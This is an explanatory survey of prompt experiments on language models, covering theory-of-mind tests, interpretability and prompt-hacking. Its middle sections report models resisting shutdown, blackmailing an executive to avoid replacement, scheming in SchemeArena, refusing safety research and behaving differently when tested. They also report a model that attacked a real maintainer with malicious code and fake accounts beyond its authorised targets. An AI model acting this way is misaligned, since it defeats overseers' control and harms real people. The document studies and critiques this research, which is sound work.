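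Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) ran this stricter test in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. Small models largely kept to the ordinary meanings of the labels, while the largest often followed the reversed meanings. Large models could therefore learn a new pairing from examples, an ability that experiments with random labels could not reveal.

### The theory-of-mind dispute

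Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else knows, believes or wants. Psychologists often test it in children with a story about a false belief. For instance, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". A child who understands that beliefs can be false will say that Sam expects chocolate.

In early 2023, Michal Kosinski's preprint *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* reported that recent GPT models solved many such problems. Tomer Ullman (2023) replied with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. One alteration made the bag transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed the bag contained chocolate. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score, because a model can pass the standard version without reasoning about beliefs.

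GPT-3.5's failure with the transparent bag shows that its success on the original story didn't depend on tracking what Sam could see, but doesn't show why it failed. The model may have matched the story to the familiar version and given the familiar answer, or it may have been able to reason about beliefs but failed to connect "transparent" with being able to see inside. The prompt also drew attention to the label, which would be odd if the label had no bearing on the answer. Adding a sentence in which Sam looks through the plastic and notices the popcorn would help distinguish these explanations. If the model then answered correctly, it had probably failed to infer from "transparent" that Sam could see the popcorn.

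*Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (Kosinski, 2024) included altered versions of each story in the test. Each of the 40 tasks had eight scenarios: a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to solve a task. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks and GPT-3.5 solved 20%. A model that always repeated the label would have failed every task, and one that guessed between two answers would have solved about one in 256.

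This strict scoring also makes the models look further apart than they were on single stories. If errors were independent, solving 75% of tasks would mean getting about 96% of stories right, and solving 20% would mean getting about 82% right. The controls rule out the simplest shortcuts, but not the possibility that GPT-4 had learned from many similar stories in its training text.

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) used a second wording to explain a failure. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the open model LLaMA2-70B a range of tests and compared their answers with people's. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on most of the tests, but poorly on stories about a faux pas. In one story, Lisa visits Jill, who has just bought new curtains, and calls them horrible. The test asks whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The expected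 answer is no, but GPT-4 tended to reply that the story didn't give enough information.

GPT-4 might have failed to infer that Lisa didn't know, or it might have made the inference but not stated it as fact because the story only implies it. Strachan and colleagues therefore asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 made almost no errors. The new question removed the option of saying that there wasn't enough information, but it gave no hint about which answer was right, so a model that couldn't make the inference would have been right about half the time. They concluded that GPT-4 had been too cautious to commit to an answer.

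LLaMA2-70B outscored people on the original test, but the right answer there was always that the speaker didn't know, so a model could do well by always saying so. In new versions of the stories, the speaker probably did know, or the story gave no indication either way. LLaMA2-70B still tended to say the speaker didn't know, even when nothing in the story suggested this, so its high score probably came from this bias.

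In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found that the answer also depends on whether the question asks what a character knows or what they will do next. In one story, a shopper picks up a closed tube of crisps that have gone mouldy. GPT-4o nearly always recognised what the characters in such stories didn't know, but it correctly predicted what they would do next only about half the time. Reminding it of its own answer about what the character knew raised this to about 83%. GPT-4o could therefore infer the belief and use it, but often didn't use it unless the prompt mentioned it.

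All of these models date from 2022 to 2024, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The sequence of tests also doesn't establish whether any model has a theory of mind in the sense that people do.

### What behaviour reveals about mechanism

Holtzman and Tan compare prompting with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model through its weights and internal activations. They use three levels of explanation that the neuroscientist David Marr set out in 1982:

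- **Computational:** what the system does, and why
- **Algorithmic:** what steps and representations it uses
- **Implementation:** how the physical system carries them out

They think prompting works best at the computational level and interpretability at the implementation level, and that both can contribute to the algorithmic level in between. They cite the cipher results as an example of the computational level, because GPT-4's success on shifts of 1, 3 and 13 suggests which training text shaped the ability. They add that interpretability is hard to scale to large models and requires a precise hypothesis about what to look for, which often comes from observing behaviour. For instance, researchers had seen language models copy earlier text before they identified induction heads, the internal components that do much of this copying.

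McCoy and colleagues apply the same levels slightly differently. Researchers know what task a language model was trained on, and they can inspect every weight if the developer allows it. The main unknown is the algorithm between the task and the weights.

A model's behaviour can rule out some algorithms without access to its weights. If GPT-4 had applied one general procedure equally well to every shift, it wouldn't have scored 82% on rot-1 and 2% on rot-2. But these scores alone don't show whether it had memorised words in the common ciphers or had learned a separate procedure for each. Musawi and Lu's results suggest that testing random strings helps distinguish these two explanations.

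The main objection is that different internal processes can produce the same answers. Shift ciphers illustrate this because decoding them is a form of modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Interpretability researchers have found that some small networks trained on modular addition represent each number as a point on a circle and add two numbers by adding their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that other networks average the positions of the two points instead. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can determine the sum from that line. Both methods give correct sums, so measuring accuracy alone can't distinguish them.

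The two methods do produce different output probabilities. When two points are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and gives little indication of the line. A network that averages therefore assigns lower probability to its answers for such pairs than for others, even if it gets them all right. Holtzman and Tan count output probabilities as behaviour, so a behavioural experiment could in principle detect this. But an experimenter would have little reason to compare those pairs with others without already knowing about the averaging method, which researchers discovered by looking inside the networks.

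A mathematical model fitted to behaviour doesn't settle the mechanism either. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small open models random strings and asked which shift had produced them. The strings contained no evidence for any shift, so any consistent preference had to come from elsewhere. The researchers assumed that

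y<sub>i</sub> = u + δ<sub>i</sub> + noise

where y<sub>i</sub> is the log odds that the model gives each shift after string i, compared with a reference shift. The term u is the model's constant preference, or prior, and δ<sub>i</sub> is the evidence in the string. With random strings δ<sub>i</sub> is zero, so the estimate of u is close to the average of the observed log odds.

All three models favoured some shifts. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured one, which Cheng and colleagues think may reflect the popularity of Caesar's shift of 3. Or the model may just favour certain numbers in any context, which an experimenter could check by asking it to choose a number from 0 to 25 without mentioning ciphers. Cheng and colleagues stress that u summarises a model's behaviour and needn't correspond to anything stored inside it.

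They also applied the method to questions about social groups that the text doesn't give enough information to answer. Gemma 3 4B had similar overall bias scores for questions about disability and religion. On disability, it rarely answered "unknown" and often chose both the stereotyped and the opposite answer. On religion, it mostly answered "unknown", but favoured the stereotype when it didn't. The overall score therefore couldn't distinguish these two patterns of behaviour, let alone the processes behind them.

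## What prompt experiments show about motives

The cipher and false-belief tests measured what models can do. Researchers have also changed the wording of prompts to find out why a model does something its instructions forbid. A motive, in the sense these experiments can test, is a tendency to favour an outcome across many different prompts, including ones that don't mention that outcome. The tendency needn't involve feelings or awareness.

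The most thoroughly argued dispute of this kind is about shutdown. When told that their computer was about to shut down, some models took steps to prevent it. They may have favoured their own survival, or they may have received two conflicting instructions without being clearly told which took priority.

### The first shutdown reports

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of simple maths problems and sent each one a shutdown notice partway through. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs, while Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 never did.

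Palisade then told the models in advance to "allow yourself to be shut down". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every run, but three OpenAI models still resisted in some runs. Critics objected that a model couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down, so Palisade tried four clearer wordings, which reduced resistance but didn't always end it. The mildest asked the model to allow the shutdown even if it hadn't completed the task, but codex-mini, a programming model, still prevented it in 47% of runs. The strongest used capitals and gave the instruction priority over "literally any other instruction".

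Palisade made two more prompt changes to test for a survival motive. Replacing "yourself" with "the machine" lowered resistance in o3 but not in the other models. Adding that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would never run again, raised resistance substantially in every model tested. Palisade warned that this last prompt was unrealistic, and one of its researchers later wrote that they mostly didn't consider a survival drive a good explanation. The inference account offers another possible explanation: a sentence about the only copy of an AI resembles fiction in which machines fight back, so it could make that kind of story more probable without affecting any preference for survival.

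A reader of Palisade's report reran its tests with the instructions rewritten as a scoring rule. The model earned points for its task until a shutdown notice came, and after that only for shutting down. Under this rule, telling the model that it would never run again did not appreciably change resistance. The reader took this as evidence that the models were acting as if a hidden grader would score the task, as in their training. But the reader had tried many versions of the instructions on two of the models and kept the best, so the low resistance of those two partly reflects prompt engineering.

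### Google DeepMind's variations

Researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar test, at first for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model requested maths problems one at a time with a fixed command and had to submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would shut the machine down. To comply, the model had to issue the command again and give up the chance to submit. The team ran the full test 1,000 times in each condition.

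| Condition | Episodes in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown notice may come and that the model must allow it | 84% |
| Explicit statement that allowing shutdown has priority | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown requested only after the task is finished | 100% |

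Under the last three conditions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in every episode, with 500 episodes each. The team had developed the wording on Gemini, so this was a useful check that it worked on other models too. With no failures in 1,000 episodes, the true rate of non-compliance is probably below 0.3%.

The 7% compliance rate reflects a strict definition. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model issued the command on the very next turn, so submitting the answers early or saving them counted as non-compliance. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the 93% non-compliance rate here isn't comparable with o3's 79 out of 100. The difference in definitions may also explain why Gemini always complied with the instruction in Palisade's test but only 84% of the time here.

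The team also examined Gemini's reasoning in the episodes where it did not comply. The idea that the shutdown notice might be part of the challenge appeared in 33% of these episodes without a warning and 89% with one. Because the warning made non-compliance much rarer, these shares correspond to about 31% and 14% of all episodes in each condition. Non-compliance without this idea fell from about 62% of episodes to 2%. There is no matching figure for complying episodes, so the idea may not have caused the non-compliance.

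The first prompt to reach 100% compliance made two changes. It gave shutdown priority and told the model to keep issuing the command. The team added the second instruction because Gemini sometimes took no action, apparently as a way to let the shutdown happen. This counted as non-compliance under the strict definition, although it is close to the opposite of resistance. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from clearer directions about how to comply. Testing a prompt with only those directions would show how much.

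### What each explanation predicts

The dispute involves three explanations, although the participants often discuss only two. A model might favour survival for its own sake, it might avoid shutdown only because it can't finish its task once it is off, or it might be unable to tell which instruction has priority.

| Change to the test | Survival for its own sake | Survival as a means to the task | Unclear priority |
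|---|---|---|---|
| Give shutdown priority over the task | Some resistance remains | Resistance remains only if the task outweighs the instruction | Resistance ends |
| Request shutdown after the task is finished | Resistance remains | Resistance ends | Resistance ends |
| Say that the model will be wiped | Resistance rises | No change | No change |

DeepMind's results match every prediction in the last column. They also match the middle column if the models gave an explicit instruction more weight than the maths problems. The finished-task condition is the best evidence against a strong preference for survival, because it removed the conflict without adding a firmer instruction to comply. It can't distinguish between the other two explanations, because both predict full compliance.

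In Palisade's experiments, models resisted shutdown more often when the prompt said they would "never run again". This fits the first column of the table, although the models may have treated the scenario as fiction. DeepMind's prompt about being wiped produced no such increase, but it also explicitly gave shutdown priority. The two findings are compatible if a threat to the model affects its behavior only when its instructions don't clearly put shutdown first.

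### Palisade's larger study

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) extended Palisade's tests to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95% of trials when they were not instructed to comply. When the user's message told them to comply, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when it was told that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, but in only 2% when the prompt gave the instruction to comply priority over all others.

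Grok 4's results are a problem for the unclear-priority explanation. A human reader would understand from an instruction to allow shutdown even at the task's expense that shutdown takes priority, yet this instruction lowered Grok 4's resistance by only five points. Either Grok 4 found the priority unclear, or it understood and gave the task more weight until the wording became much stronger. DeepMind's team tried Palisade's clearer wordings in its own test and found them less effective than the wordings DeepMind had written, so wordings that people would consider equally plain can differ a good deal in their effect.

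Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Palisade had seen the same effect in its earlier tests and found it puzzling, since OpenAI trains its models to rank developers above users. None of the three explanations predicts this. Models may be more likely to follow an instruction when it is next to the task it limits. Moving an unrelated instruction, such as a request to answer in French, between the same two places would show whether the effect has anything to do with shutdown.

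Thorstad points out that one model out of thirteen accounts for most of the persistent resistance, and that many of the other results could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is a fair summary of the rates. But DeepMind's tests didn't include Grok 4, the most persistently resistant model, so they don't show that the wording that worked on three other models would have worked on it.

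### No motive, or a weaker one?

In a long exchange about what the 100% in DeepMind's post meant, one critic argued that "ambiguity" was the wrong diagnosis. On this view, a model can treat staying on as useful for its task and still give more weight to an explicit instruction, so adding the instruction shows only which of the two is stronger. The instruction also covers only the behaviour it names, and nobody can list in advance everything a model might do to complete its task.

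A member of the DeepMind team accepted that the models resisted shutdown to complete the task in the prompt. The researcher distinguished this motive from a general preference for staying on, which a model would acquire in training and carry from one prompt to the next. Wanting to complete the task was enough to explain the results. They didn't rule out a general preference, but the researcher no longer considered the shutdown tests evidence for one.

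The critic thought this distinction mattered little, because almost any task is harder to finish after a shutdown, so a model could develop resistance in each session without carrying anything over. The researcher thought it mattered a great deal, because if resistance comes only from the task in the prompt, whoever writes the prompt can add a constraint that outranks the task. By this point they largely agreed about the data but disagreed about how worrying it was.

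Another commenter objected that the original instructions weren't very ambiguous, since someone told during a quiz to let a person take their pen wouldn't hide it. A DeepMind author replied that an escape room was a better comparison. If a player reaches for a key and a voice announces that taking it will end the game early, the player may well assume that the announcement is part of the puzzle. The 89% figure gives this reply some support.

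The critic is right about the logic, because a model that prefers survival can still get a perfect score. Suppose the preference multiplies the odds of resistance by eight. Under a vague prompt that would otherwise produce resistance in 20% of episodes, the preference raises the rate to 67%. Under an explicit prompt that would otherwise produce it in 0.01% of episodes, the preference raises the rate to only 0.08%. At that rate, DeepMind's team would have had about a 45% chance of seeing no resistance in 1,000 episodes.

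The condition with explicit priority is a good test of whether an instruction can control the behaviour, but it is poorly suited to detecting a weak motive. A wording under which the model resists about half the time would be better for that. The experimenter could add either "this machine holds the only copy of you" or "this machine holds the only copy of a family's photographs". Both raise the stakes of a shutdown, but only the first concerns the model's survival. If the two sentences increased resistance equally, a preference for survival would not be needed to explain the increase.

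The DeepMind researchers' main conclusion was that ambiguous instructions caused the resistance in this test. They did not rule out a mild preference for survival, and wrote that the test was too noisy to measure one with confidence. They also wrote that resistance might return in a modified version of the test.

In another experiment, Anthropic placed models in a fictional company where an executive planned to replace them. Most still blackmailed the executive without a goal conflict, when they had no explicit goal and the replacement shared the company's aims. Anthropic couldn't say how much of this came from a preference for survival, faulty reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion of the set-up.

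### Anecdotes, controls and cover stories

Summerfield and colleagues object to the way researchers build such scenarios. They compare work on AI scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals that people didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers reported striking moments, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace systematically reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it.

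The first part of the critique concerns anecdotes. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and lied that it was blind. People seldom mention that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

They also find that many studies lack control conditions. A study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, though an ordinary bad move would look the same. In a study of deliberate underperformance, the prompt told the models to give wrong answers, so the results may show only that models follow instructions.

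Summerfield and colleagues' third complaint is that the theory is too weak to determine which results would count as scheming and which as following instructions, so the cover story can shape how a result is interpreted. They imagine a model that is told to recommend dessert A and also learns that dessert B is better. If the model wavered between the two, nobody would see a threat to humanity, yet they consider this formally equivalent to many findings about scheming, including wavering between answering questions and shutting down.

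Finally, they argue that words such as "pretending" and "willing" attribute beliefs and desires to models without enough evidence. They stress that they are calling for better methods and don't regard scheming as impossible.

The dessert comparison is a proposed control condition, and it would have to be run before it could explain the shutdown results. If models wavered as often over desserts as over shutdown, conflicting instructions would be enough to explain those results. If they wavered far more over shutdown, something about shutdown would need explaining. The two cases also differ because recommending the wrong dessert is a choice between two answers, while many of the models in Palisade's tests acted to disable a mechanism. A closer match would keep the maths problems and the mechanism but replace the shutdown notice with a notice that a printer, which the model needs to deliver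 its answers, is about to switch off.

### Crossing the suspected causes

Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios for *SchemeArena* because earlier work had used only a small number. In each, a model works on a short, harmless task with files and tools. They varied four factors in the prompt: whether it assigned a long-term goal (such as securing the model's own continued use), applied pressure (for instance, by threatening replacement), hinted at a strategy, and said that someone was monitoring the model. They tested seven combinations of these factors and used a language model to judge which runs contained scheming.

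| Model | Long-term goal, no hint | Light hint | Detailed hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 63% | 69% |
| o1 | 74% | 71% | 98% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 99% | – |

The scheming rate was between 22 and 32% with none of the factors present. Pressure alone added only 2 to 8 percentage points. This small increase is weak evidence against a strong survival motive, since the pressure was often a threat to the model's future. A stated long-term goal made a much larger difference.

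Summerfield and colleagues' objection applies to that difference. A model that pursues a long-term goal given in its prompt is partly following instructions. The goal also makes it easier to meet the definition of scheming, which requires signs of a misaligned objective and signs of concealment, because a model that reasons about its assigned goal already shows some signs of a misaligned objective. Ruan and colleagues present the results with a stated goal as evidence of propensity, but elsewhere they classify prompts with explicit goals as tests of capability, which seems more accurate.

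Telling models that someone was monitoring their actions, but not their reasoning, raised the rate by about 5 points in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1 and o4-mini. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the notice may make the conflict more salient. The models could equally have used the notice to infer what kind of story the prompt was setting up.

The absolute rates mean little, partly because Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it when the prompt contained a goal and a light hint. This excluded scenarios in which every model behaved well. The validation of the judge is also weaker than its score of 90.7% suggests. Against human labels, the judge had an accuracy of 83.03%, a precision of 83.03% and a recall of 100%, which is possible only if it never correctly cleared a run. The validation therefore shows that the judge finds scheming where people do, but not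 that it can recognise when there is none. This matters most for the rates of 22 to 32% measured with no factors present, because some of those cases could be false alarms.

### The replayed UK incident

In July 2026, UK AISI tested how well models could solve a computer-security challenge with internet access on and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model, Claude Mythos 5, did so in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

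Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so an obvious hypothesis was that it attacked because it took them for characters in the exercise. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) presents a follow-up investigation, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments in full.

During a long task, software periodically replaces the model's history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then made up to 16 further edits indicating, among other things, that the internet was live and that the maintainer was a real person, unrelated to the exercise and outside the authorised targets. From there they either let the run continue with simulated tools or asked the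 model direct questions. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of editing, from none of the 16 edits to all of them.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits, by preparing or attempting a further attack. After about four edits, however, most of its answers to direct questions stated that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Adding a section that explicitly forbade the attack reduced the number of attacks to 3 in 25.

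The null result rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis, that Mythos 5 attacked only because nothing in its context indicated that the maintainer was real. This conclusion is much more convincing than it would be from the attack rate alone, because the model's answers to the direct questions did change. If the answers had also stayed the same, the model might have overlooked the edits.

Several other explanations fit the same attack rate. Mythos 5 may have registered the facts when asked but not used them while working, much as GPT-4o could state what a character knew without using it to predict what the character would do. It may have used the facts but given them less weight than completing the task. Or it may have read them, reasoned its way back to the view that the maintainer was simulated, and acted on that view.

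There is also a ceiling effect, the reverse of the one in DeepMind's results. If a model already attacks in nearly every run, new information could greatly weaken its tendency to attack before the rate changed. And the edited summary still described an attack in progress and listed further steps, so the experiment shows that the facts didn't stop Mythos 5 partway through, but not that it would have started the attack knowing them.

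The explicit ban worked far better than stating the facts, just as an explicit priority did in the shutdown tests. But the prompt with the ban also repeated that the maintainer was real and told the model to undo its earlier actions, so the ban may not account for the whole difference. With 25 samples, the true attack rate under the ban could be from about 3% to 31%.

Järviniemi and colleagues found the same gap between answers and actions in most of the other models they tested, but its size depended on the question. Six of seven models often attacked in conditions where they said an attack would harm a real person. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap. A claim that a model "knew" what it was doing therefore depends partly on how the experimenter phrased the question.

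The researchers suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion would let it carry on with the task. For example, it often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files too. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it seems, because the maintainer was real, and bad arguments will mostly support the false answer. Replaying the task with a maintainer who really was simulated would show whether the invalid arguments still favoured that view.

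Another result from Järviniemi and colleagues is harder to explain unless the task influenced the model's judgement. They questioned Mythos 5 after each turn of the 25 runs with all 16 edits. As the attack went on, the model said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. Another model reviewed the tool outputs from those runs. It judged that the new evidence pointed against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs and supported a link in only one. The researchers think the bias probably serves task completion, but they had no access to the training process and call their evidence for its cause indirect.

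### From rates to propensities

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges to see whether the behaviour was limited to one incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Four other models did so in 0.3% to 8% of runs, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

Both models had an attack rate of zero, but that doesn't mean they are equally inclined to attack. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly described the attack as harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier. The experimenters could test this by removing an obstacle from half of the scenarios. If the models' stated reasons are accurate, the attack rate should rise in GPT-5.5 and stay near zero in Opus 5.5.

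Refusal can also hide a propensity. In UK AISI's earlier study of sabotage, Souly and colleagues found no confirmed cases, but two of the four models often refused to engage with the safety research. A model that refuses the work has no chance to sabotage it, so those runs provide little evidence of what it would have done after accepting.

Models' awareness of being tested makes it harder to compare older and newer ones. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of the simulated challenges, while later Anthropic models, which attacked much less, raised it far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, so its 32% attack rate may not carry over to a setting it considers real. The attacks were still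 outside its assigned task, whether or not they could have harmed anyone.

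## Selective prompts, replication and change between models

The reader who reran Palisade's shutdown tests tried many versions of the instructions and kept the best, which can make a result look stronger than it is. Most experimenters could easily do the same, and anyone who sees only the final prompt can't tell how many others failed. Even a result obtained without this kind of selection may disappear when the test is repeated on a newer model.

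### Trying prompts until one works

Suppose careless typing has no effect on the length of a model's answers. An experimenter writes 20 baking requests, types each one carefully and carelessly, and tests each pair separately at the usual 5% significance level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> = 0.64

About half of the false positives would show longer answers after careless typing, so an experimenter who wants shorter answers has a 40% chance (1 − 0.975<sup>20</sup>) of getting at least one false positive in that direction. Dividing the significance threshold by 20 would lower the 64% chance of any false positive to about 5%, but readers can make that correction only if they know that 20 pairs were tested.

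Wordings of similar requests tend to give correlated results, which somewhat lowers the 64% chance of a false positive. A faulty test can raise it a great deal. For example, an experimenter who compares unrelated wordings and ignores the spread between them can get a false positive most of the time, so one or two attempts may be enough to produce one.

Rerunning the published prompts doesn't always reveal that the experimenter selected them for showing a difference. If the difference came only from random sampling of the model's answers, it will usually disappear in new answers. But if it came from a peculiarity of the prompts, such as a word that draws a short reply when it isn't capitalized, it will return every time. The experimenter will then have reported a real effect of those two prompts as an effect of careless typing.

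Experimenters can select prompts in a biased way without being dishonest, because adjusting a prompt until it "works" feels like fixing a bug, and people tend to stop adjusting when the answers match their expectations. Trial runs are harmless if the experimenter rejects prompts only for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. For example, the experimenter can drop a request because the model gave advice about nail varnish instead of bread, but not because the careless version got a long answer.

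### The comparison with p-hacking

In *Prompting Considered Harmful* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris uses the term "prompt-hacking" for practices that include leaving failed prompts out of a paper, not testing slight variations of a successful prompt, and not testing other models or repeated runs of the same one. Morris fears that a good deal of recent AI research won't replicate as a result, but does not count the affected papers.

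Morris also argues more broadly that prompting is a poor interface for users and "should be phased out as quickly as possible". People in conversation use context and ask for clarification, whereas a change of spelling can alter a model's answer. Morris suggests menus, sketches, gestures and systems that ask more questions. These might help users, but they wouldn't free researchers from choices of wording, because a menu would still have to send the model some text. The developer would choose that text, and an outside experimenter might never see it. Morris points out that some products already rewrite users' prompts behind the scenes.

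In *Prompt-Hacking*, Kosch and Feger (2025) develop the comparison with p-hacking, in which researchers adjust data or statistical tests until a result becomes significant. They add the term PARKing ("Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes"), modelled on HARKing, the practice of forming a hypothesis after seeing the results. They argue that p-hacking misuses statistical methods that are neutral in themselves, whereas a language model has biases from its training, so even careful use can't guarantee a valid analysis.

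Their advice for most data analysis is "just don't do it". That makes sense when the model is a tool for analysing interviews or survey answers, because a researcher can use another tool. It doesn't apply to experiments on the model itself, where the model's biases are part of what the experimenter wants to measure. Their recommendation to register prompts in advance and record later changes is still relevant to these experiments.

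### How many conclusions can change

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much freedom these choices give. They had 18 models label texts for 37 social science tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing, using five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the human labels and with each set of model labels. One such hypothesis is that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones.

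For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced labels that did. For 98.1% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed a significant difference, at least one combination produced labels that didn't. With only the seven best models, the figures were 69.7% and 68.1%.

These figures reflect the choice of both model and prompt, so they don't show the effect of choosing the wording alone. They are also based on treating any non-significant result from the human labels as "no difference". Some of those differences may be real but small, in which case the figures overstate the number of false positives.

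The errors clustered on certain hypotheses. Each of the seven best models gave false positives at an average rate of 26 to 30%. With at least 35 combinations, independent errors at that rate would have produced at least one false positive for almost every hypothesis, but only 69.7% had one. On those hypotheses, roughly two in five combinations were wrong. Agreement among several prompts is therefore some reassurance, but less than the same number of independent checks would give.

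Researchers who aren't trying to cheat can also reach a wrong conclusion. Baumann and colleagues averaged the error rates for cases with and without a true difference, and found that a randomly chosen prompt led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models and 50% with the smallest. Their statistical model explained only 15% of the total variation, and whether a prompt was detailed or brief and whether it included examples accounted for under 1% of the explained part. Those two features are therefore poor predictors of error, but rewording a prompt may still change the conclusion.

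When a language model scores the answers in a prompt experiment, an experimenter can also try several grading prompts and keep the one that gives the clearest effect, even without changing the prompts under study. People can check the model's scores by scoring a random sample of the answers themselves.

### Holtzman and Tan's reply

Holtzman and Tan think the critics make a category error by trying to evaluate a model without its prompt. A model only assigns probabilities. It answers questions only in combination with a prompt and a decoding method, so researchers can evaluate only that combination, much as they measure a program's speed on particular hardware. If a better prompt gives better results, the system running it has that capability. In their view, "the real issue is insufficient prompt optimization".

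The reply works for claims that something is possible. If one prompt leads a model to decode random strings in a rare cipher, the model can do it with that prompt, even if a hundred other prompts fail. The prompt must not give away the answers, and the experimenter has to measure the final score on new questions. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the experimenter tries each on 100 questions. If the errors are independent, the best prompt will score about 79% on average through luck. On new questions it will score about 70%.

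Palisade's tests show that some models can interfere with shutdown under certain instructions. Estimating how often they would do so in ordinary use requires a sample of the instructions that developers actually write. A prompt chosen because it produced the highest rate is especially unsuitable for this estimate.

Selecting prompts also undermines claims about causes. If an experimenter picks the pair of prompts with the largest difference, the selection creates a difference even when the feature under study has no effect. Holtzman and Tan's reply doesn't solve this problem, because they require prompt science to make falsifiable claims, and a search that continues until it succeeds can't falsify anything.

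### Average effects and single questions

Researchers also have freedom in choosing questions. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, asking each question 100 times with each prompt. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". Depending on the standard, a model passed a question if it was right in all 100 attempts, at least 90, or at least 51.

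GPT-4o's pass rate didn't differ significantly between the two prompts by any of the three standards. GPT-4o mini did better with "Please", but only by the loosest standard. On single questions, however, GPT-4o's accuracy differed by up to 61 percentage points in one direction and 63 in the other. Someone could therefore make politeness look helpful or harmful by reporting only the ten questions with the largest differences in that direction.

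The largest differences are too big to be sampling luck. All 20 that Meincke and colleagues list have p-values of 0.002 or less, and chance alone should produce fewer than one such value among 198 questions. But each tone had only one wording, so politeness may not be the cause. An experimenter could try "Kindly answer" and "You must answer" on the same 20 questions. If politeness affects the model's accuracy on a question, the new polite wording should shift it in the same direction as "Please" did.

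The measured effect of a prompt change also depends on how many correct answers a pass requires. Removing the instruction about how to format the answer lowered GPT-4o's pass rate by 8.6 points when a pass required 100 correct answers. When a pass required 51, the drop was 1.5 points and not significant. Meincke and colleagues conclude that formatting is consistently important, which fits their results under the strictest standard but not under the loosest.

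### "Let's think step by step" since 2022

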